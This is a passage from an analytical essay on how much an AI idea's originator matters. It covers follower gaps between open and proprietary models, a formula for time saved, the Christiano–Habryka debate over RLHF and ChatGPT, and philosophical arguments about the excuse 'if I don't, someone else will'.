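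GPT-3 and o1 helped OpenAI's competitors in different ways. DeepMind and Google could have built GPT-3 and mainly needed a reason to spend the money. By 2024 nearly every leading laboratory wanted better reasoning, but they disagreed about how to get it. Some researchers thought they would need an explicit search through possible steps, as in game-playing programs, or a reward model that scored each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither had worked well. OpenAI's announcement of o1 made simple reinforcement learning on the chain of thought look much more promising, though it didn't rule out the other two methods.

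An announcement saves less time for a follower already pursuing the right approach. If a team was two months into the correct three-month test when the announcement came, it would have finished a month later anyway, so its follower gap and counterfactual lag are both one month. A follower's start date therefore matters, but usually only the finish date is on record, and that doesn't show whether the team was nearly done when the announcement came or started just afterward.

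### Follower gaps in 2026

Most current estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best proprietary models, whose weights companies keep private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a proprietary model first reached each open model's score on a general index to the open model's release. The gap was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

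Epoch AI, a research group, reports that open models took an average of four months to catch up with older models in January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. Its test is lenient, counting an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average gap is six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models can complete.

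The gaps are longer on tests that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* puts them at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. In cybersecurity, a British government institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate.

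Models with matching scores can also differ in usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models profitable. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, but the 130 days R1 took to catch up is the time it took to match scores on the tests of early 2025, which were mostly about maths and short programs.

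The leading companies are closer to each other in capability than to the open models. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index, and that Google's newest model matched one Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Any of these companies can probably reproduce a rival's advance within a few months of learning about it. This was already true of DeepMind in 2020, but far more companies can do it now.

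Such short gaps show that building takes less time than it used to, which also shortens the counterfactual lag. They don't show that the followers would have chosen the same project on their own. The gaps may also understate the originator's lead, because they are measured from the release date, and a company can use a model privately for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

### Secrecy, more papers and AI researchers

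In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that the leading companies would publish less about their language models, and they have. Secrecy makes followers take longer to catch up. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier, and he thinks both delays slowed other developers. Although OpenAI hid the method behind o1, o1's lead lasted only 130 days, partly because much of the underlying research was already public. If laboratories had not published STaR and the work of early 2024, DeepSeek would have had more to discover.

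The effect of secrecy on counterfactual lag is less clear. Researchers who can't build on each other's results take longer to reach the next idea. But they also don't drop projects after seeing a rival publish first, so more ideas have a second team still working on them. Among the largest companies these effects may roughly cancel out, especially as employees who change jobs take ideas with them. For universities, which have few such employees and much less computing power, secrecy probably lengthens the wait.

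More researchers, or at least more papers, now address each problem. The preprint server arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that monthly submissions in all fields had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. That October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, but submissions still rose to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. If serious attempts at each problem had also doubled, the average wait would have halved under the constant-rate formula used earlier. The true effect is surely smaller, because arXiv's moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. The growing number of papers also makes a good idea easier to overlook, which lengthens the adoption lag and makes accidental rediscovery more likely.

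AI systems that do research are a stronger reason to expect short lags. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models eleven realistic tasks from its own research and publishing, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation.

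An AI system can test many approaches in parallel, so a laboratory relies less on a rival's example to learn which one works. Ideas that require a lot of trial and error should therefore arrive sooner, whoever starts first. But the leading models were trained on much of the same text and may readily suggest the same ideas. If several laboratories use similar models to choose what to try next, they will often make the same discovery within days of each other. An idea that all the models rate as unpromising could wait until someone who disagrees pursues it.

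## Whether a short lag makes the originator replaceable

Without their originators, transformers, RLHF, chain-of-thought prompting and tool-using agents would probably all have arrived no more than about eighteen months later. That lag doesn't measure how much difference the originators made, because finding an idea a year early rarely brings everything after it forward by a year. A substitute might also have wanted to do something else with the idea.

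### From an early idea to earlier results

Suppose a method makes AI research 10% faster, and its originator finds it 12 months before anyone else would have.

1. In those 12 months, researchers get through work that would otherwise have taken them 13.2 months, which puts them 1.2 months ahead.
2. After 12 months, someone else would have found the method anyway. From then on, research would go at the faster speed with or without the originator, so the lead stops growing.
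3. At the faster speed, the extra work takes 1.2 ÷ 1.1 = 1.09 months. Later milestones therefore come about 1.1 months early.

If L is the counterfactual lag and g is the speed-up as a fraction (here 0.1), then

time saved = L × g / (1 + g)

The table gives the results for the estimated lags of chain-of-thought prompting, an RLHF-trained assistant, and the transformer. The speed-ups are only illustrations.

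| Counterfactual lag | Research 1% faster | 10% faster | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 hours | 3 days | 2 weeks |
| 9 months | 3 days | 25 days | 4½ months |
| 18 months | 5 days | 7 weeks | 9 months |

The formula overestimates the value of an idea that cuts costs once instead of speeding up research. If a new design halves the cost of training, a field that gets it a year late still has the same lower cost from then on. Later models would arrive on time, except for the effect of anything researchers would have learned from a year with better ones. But the formula underestimates the value of an idea that a project can't start without. If the project takes a fixed time, a 12-month delay in the idea delays the result by the full 12 months.

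The error can be much larger if the early discovery changes something that lasts. An early success may start a race in which companies keep spending more than they would have if the same success had come a year later from a less threatening rival. If research stays 10% faster permanently, a milestone that needed ten years of work at the old speed comes almost 11 months early, ten times the earlier figure. A shift of investment can also last, since researchers who have changed fields don't all go back, and companies keep the data centres they have built. A lasting standard, such as the protocol that connects agents to tools, may change what people use without changing when milestones are reached.

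Progress can also catch up after a delay. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and companies would have spent less on large models, leaving them more room to increase spending quickly later. He expects such effects to cancel most of the benefit of the delay. This is plausible for spending, which a rich company can raise quickly from a low level, but he doesn't calculate how much of the delay would be made up.

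### Days or months

Christiano and Habryka, who disagreed about whether others would have built RLHF, also estimated the size of its effects. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought this put him among the hundred people who had sped up AI the most, but not the top ten.

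They argued longer about ChatGPT. Habryka estimated that its release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until Habryka explained that total investment for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google and Microsoft. ChatGPT would then have raised investment by 2 to 5%, which Christiano accepted. He guessed that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he thought the release had brought it forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

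Most of the difference comes from Habryka's assumption about where the new money would go. Habryka expected much of it to go directly into the pursuit of general intelligence, and so to have 3 to 5 times as much effect per dollar as ordinary AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 20 weeks, which already covers Habryka's range. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and thought the new money would add to total investment. Habryka admitted that the multiplier was a guess, and nobody in the discussion had data to test it.

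The formula for time saved offers a rough check. Christiano thought that if ChatGPT hadn't shown the public how good language models had become, GPT-4 probably would have. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. For a 15-week lead to save 1 to 4 weeks, the surge of interest must have made research 7 to 36% faster. To save 8 weeks, it must have more than doubled the speed of research, and no speed-up could have saved 16 weeks. Habryka's estimate therefore requires a longer lag or an effect that lasted. A longer lag is possible because GPT-4 might have attracted less attention without a free chatbot to introduce it. A lasting effect is also possible. Habryka mainly feared that Google and Microsoft would keep racing each other and make regulation harder.

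Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. This isn't directly comparable with Christiano's estimate of a few days, which covered only his own contribution rather than the effect of the whole method.

### Effects that add up to more than the total

Early in the argument, Christiano objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit couldn't be right in general. If ChatGPT had such a large effect on investment, then so did the founding of OpenAI, the transformer, Google's decisions and Microsoft's willingness to invest, and together these would explain far more variation than there was. He later corrected himself, noting that the variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't have to add up to any particular total.

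His example uses a standard deviation of $100 billion, so investment in a typical year is about that far above or below what people expected. The variance is the square of this, 100² = 10,000. If a hundred independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, each has a variance of 10² = 100, and their variances add up to 10,000. All the effects are real, and their sizes add up to $1 trillion, but in any given year most of them cancel out.

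When people depend on each other, their counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total impact. A commenter gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started the company alone. Each has a counterfactual effect equal to the company's whole impact, so the two effects add up to twice that impact.

In multiple discovery, people who are each replaceable can be hard to replace as a group, so their individual counterfactual effects add up to less than their joint effect. Without Bell, Gray would probably have produced a telephone soon afterwards, and vice versa. Each man's counterfactual effect is therefore small, even though the two of them invented the telephone and it changed the world. Similarly, removing Christiano and Irving would have delayed RLHF much less than removing everyone who learned the method at OpenAI.

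Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects giving each of n contributors 1/n of the result. He discusses factories whose pollution harms people only in combination, and argues that an owner's share of the total harm has no particular connection with what would have happened if that owner had stopped polluting. Equal shares may be a fair way to divide a prize between Bell and Gray, but they wouldn't have helped Bell decide whether to spend 1876 on the telephone or on something nobody else was attempting.

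### Sooner and differently

A commenter argued to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, he had sped up dangerous AI. Christiano answered that it matters whether people do something sooner and in a different way, and that this is the main kind of effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. He added that one would still have to weigh any harm from RLHF against its benefits.

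Whether a lag of a few weeks matters depends on which weeks are lost. Christiano, discussing the downsides of his work, writes that speeding up a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" by a week does no major harm, partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks of AI. If the wakeup and dangerous AI both come a week earlier, the world loses a week from before the wakeup, when little safety work was happening. If a race shortens the time between the two, the lost weeks come from the period when most of the safety work happens, so losing them does more harm.

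The early arrival of RLHF could matter for its benefits to AI safety but not for any harm from faster AI progress, because few people worked on safety and a new method could change that small field much more than AI research as a whole. Suppose RLHF came 12 months early and, over those months, made general AI progress 0.3% faster and safety research 10% faster. Later AI milestones would come about a day early, and later safety results more than a month early.

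That defence works only if safety researchers could use the extra time. Christiano says the most compelling argument against his impact is that they mostly couldn't. Much of the planned follow-up work, in which AI systems help people judge answers, didn't work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected interesting results from one of GPT-3's smaller versions and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have worked on something better suited to small models while others developed RLHF.

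Even a short lead is valuable when benefits build up every day. If a treatment saves 1,000 lives a week, finding it three weeks early saves 3,000 people, even if somebody else was certain to find it. Changing the form an idea takes can be worth more than a lead, because the effect may last beyond the point when someone else would have had the idea. Christiano claims some credit of this kind too. He thinks early RLHF encouraged developers to use a flexible method whose reward they could adjust, instead of a collection of improvised fixes. That claim is harder to assess than one about timing, since the improvised fixes might have been temporary.

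### "If I don't, someone else will"

People have long used replaceability as an excuse. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since someone else could always be hired. Yet the excuse is hard to refute if we judge actions only by their consequences, as Glover thinks we should.

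Glover responds by looking for consequences the scientist has overlooked. Someone who turns down the job can do more useful research elsewhere, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. A refusal on principle may influence colleagues, and leaves the scientist free to campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Doing work one thinks is wrong can also damage one's honesty and self-respect. But Glover accepts that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job.

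Glover is stricter about harms that merely seem too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager would notice one missing bean, but they all go hungry again. By what Glover calls the principle of divisibility, each bandit has still done as much harm as by stealing one lunch. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of his essay for students, describes a related mistake called a size illusion, in which people dismiss saving a life because it does so little to end a famine. Speeding up AI by three days can look negligible for the same reason, but if a hundred researchers each do so and their effects add up, AI arrives about ten months earlier.

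Replaceability is different because the originator may really have contributed almost nothing. But the same discount then applies to good work. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) gives a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week credit for only one if the next-best applicant would have saved nine. A researcher who accepts little blame for speeding up AI because RLHF would soon have come anyway should also claim little credit for making chatbots safer. Habryka recalled that people who defended working on RLHF had also argued that it might well not happen without them.

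A short lag also cannot turn harmful work into good work. Suppose an idea does $100 million of good and $150 million of harm a year, and would have arrived nine months later without its originator. The originator's contribution is then $75 million of good and about $113 million of harm, so it is still harmful overall. The balance can change only if the good and the harm would have been delayed by different amounts, for example because a substitute would have brought the same dangers without the same safeguards.

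Barnett and colleagues face this problem too. If full automation is as inevitable as they say, their company can change little except when it happens, and hastening it brings the harms forward along with the benefits. Drago quotes an essay in which Barnett gave roughly a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Earlier automation would leave governments less time to prepare for such a fall. Drago also rejects the excuse on principle, comparing "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders."

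Many philosophers agree with him that an act can be wrong even if it changes nothing for the victim. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, describes a case by Victor Tadros in which a soldier about to kill a villager offers a traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for the traveller to accept. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, study how replaceability affects people's judgements of responsibility, which depend on what could have happened as well as on what did. Their work doesn't address how people should assign responsibility.

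Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of harm that handles these cases either. The usual definition is that an event harms people if they would have been better off without it. This implies that a person who acted when a substitute was waiting did no harm. *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* proposes asking instead whether someone's act left the victim worse off than doing nothing would have. That helps with people who would otherwise have done something worse themselves, but it doesn't seem to help when a rival would have acted if the first person had done nothing. Another strategy, which goes back to Derek Parfit, is to say that several acts can harm someone together, but *Plural harm* argues that two leading versions of this strategy fail.

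### How good the evidence for a substitute must be

The excuse also has to be true, and people in the arms trade easily assume that it is. After Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on protesters in 2014, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that its origin was "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought tear gas from the United States. Christensen thinks a seller should presume the excuse is false, since a customer normally chooses a supplier for some advantage in quality or price. He says that officials who approve a sale without checking act wrongly in one sense, even if another seller turns out to have been available. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) likewise argues that replacing American weapons is more complicated for the buyer than the phrase suggests.

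Researchers can't know who would replace them, and structural biologists, at least, greatly overestimated how likely they were to be scooped. A scientist who uses a rival as an excuse should be able to name one, or show that several groups are working on the same problem. This is often possible in AI. By 2017, it was easy to see that several teams were working on machine translation without recurrence, but someone who started work on human feedback in 2015 would have had much less reason to expect others to do the same work soon.

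Christensen also notes that another supplier may not simply replace the first, because more sellers bring prices down and an oppressive government can then buy more weapons. AI companies can likewise add to one another's effects. When a second company releases a cheap model, customers may use more AI in total, and the first company may respond by moving faster.

### A substitute with different aims

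Bernard Williams made the scientist's problem harder with the example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If George refuses, the laboratory will hire someone who would pursue the research with far greater zeal, so George could slow the work by accepting. Williams thought George's integrity still gave him a strong reason to refuse. Glover is less sympathetic to such reasons, because George's refusal may harm other people.

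MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George but thinks many people in controversial jobs are in a different position. His main example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires this decision. Schindler's case shows that working for a terrible organisation can be right when the replacement would be worse, but it was unusually clear because he could see whom he was saving.

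People who build advanced AI for safety reasons often make George's argument for accepting the job, saying that less careful developers would otherwise be in the lead. George would keep the zealous chemist out by filling the only vacancy, but an AI company that builds a powerful system first doesn't stop a reckless rival from building one too. It may even help rivals by showing them what is worth attempting, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and o1. The argument therefore works only if the careful company gains something that its rivals can't simply copy, such as influence over standards or time to study the dangers, and this outweighs the help it gives them.

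Entering the field can also encourage others to enter, the kind of effect Glover calls a spiral. People who sell a currency, for example, reduce confidence in it and so lead others to sell. A company that joins an AI race for safety reasons gives the next one a reason to join, and a company that stays out makes it slightly easier for others to stay out. Nobody can say in advance how strong the spiral will be, but ignoring it means counting only the part of the effect that favours joining.

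A discoverer's aims also affect what people build with a harmless idea. GCHQ, for example, discovered public-key cryptography first but isn't known to have thought of digital signatures. An originator with unusual aims can therefore be hard to replace even when a rival is only weeks behind.

### Crowded and neglected ideas

Someone with a small budget can rarely speed up a crowded field by much. Suppose a funder has to choose between two projects. The first is a popular idea that would be worth $100 million a year to the world. The grant has a 50% chance of success, but success would bring the idea forward by only one month, so the expected benefit is

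0.5 × $100 million ÷ 12 = $4.2 million

The second idea would be worth only $20 million a year and has a 10% chance of success. However, nobody else is pursuing it, and without the grant it would wait ten years:

0.1 × $20 million × 10 = $20 million

With these numbers, the neglected idea is the better choice if its chance of success is above about 2%. The ten-year wait matters most and is the hardest figure to check. If an unknown rival would have finished in one year, the second project is worth only $2 million.

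An idea may also be neglected because it is bad. Before paying for it, a funder should look for people who considered it and ask why they gave up. A failed attempt is a good reason to stay away, but other people's lack of interest is little evidence either way about whether the idea would work. The funder also has to pay for the work of getting the idea noticed. If a builder publishes a neglected idea without convincing tests or a usable product, hardly anyone may use it, as happened with Mendel's work.

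Money for a crowded idea often replaces someone else's money. If another funder would have paid for the project, the grant's effect is whatever that funder does with the money saved, which might be excellent or useless. MacAskill makes a similar point about careers. Someone who takes a competitive charity job mostly changes who does the work, whereas a donor can pay for additional workers. The donor adds workers only if the work would otherwise have gone unfunded.

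Sometimes a small builder should still work on a neglected part of a crowded idea. A few engineers can't make agents arrive much sooner, but they might design better permission checks before thousands of tools depend on a protocol that lacks them. The same effort three years later would achieve far less. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight are another exception, since nobody can choose them for their value in advance. A funder who wants some of these ideas has to make small grants to curious people and accept that most of the grants will produce nothing important.

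Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to assist people, argues that such tools are worth backing now because early work on them could last. As more people buy them, developers get quicker feedback and costs fall, as they did with solar panels. He also thinks the opportunity may close, because people who have lost their jobs to automation can't buy tools that would have helped them compete. If he is right, the ordinary formula greatly understates the value of starting early. His company would benefit if others believed this, and he admits the plan is speculative. The market for AI assistants is very crowded, but his more specific proposals, such as models that each serve one person and run on equipment that person controls, are closer to the kind of neglected idea a small funder should look for.
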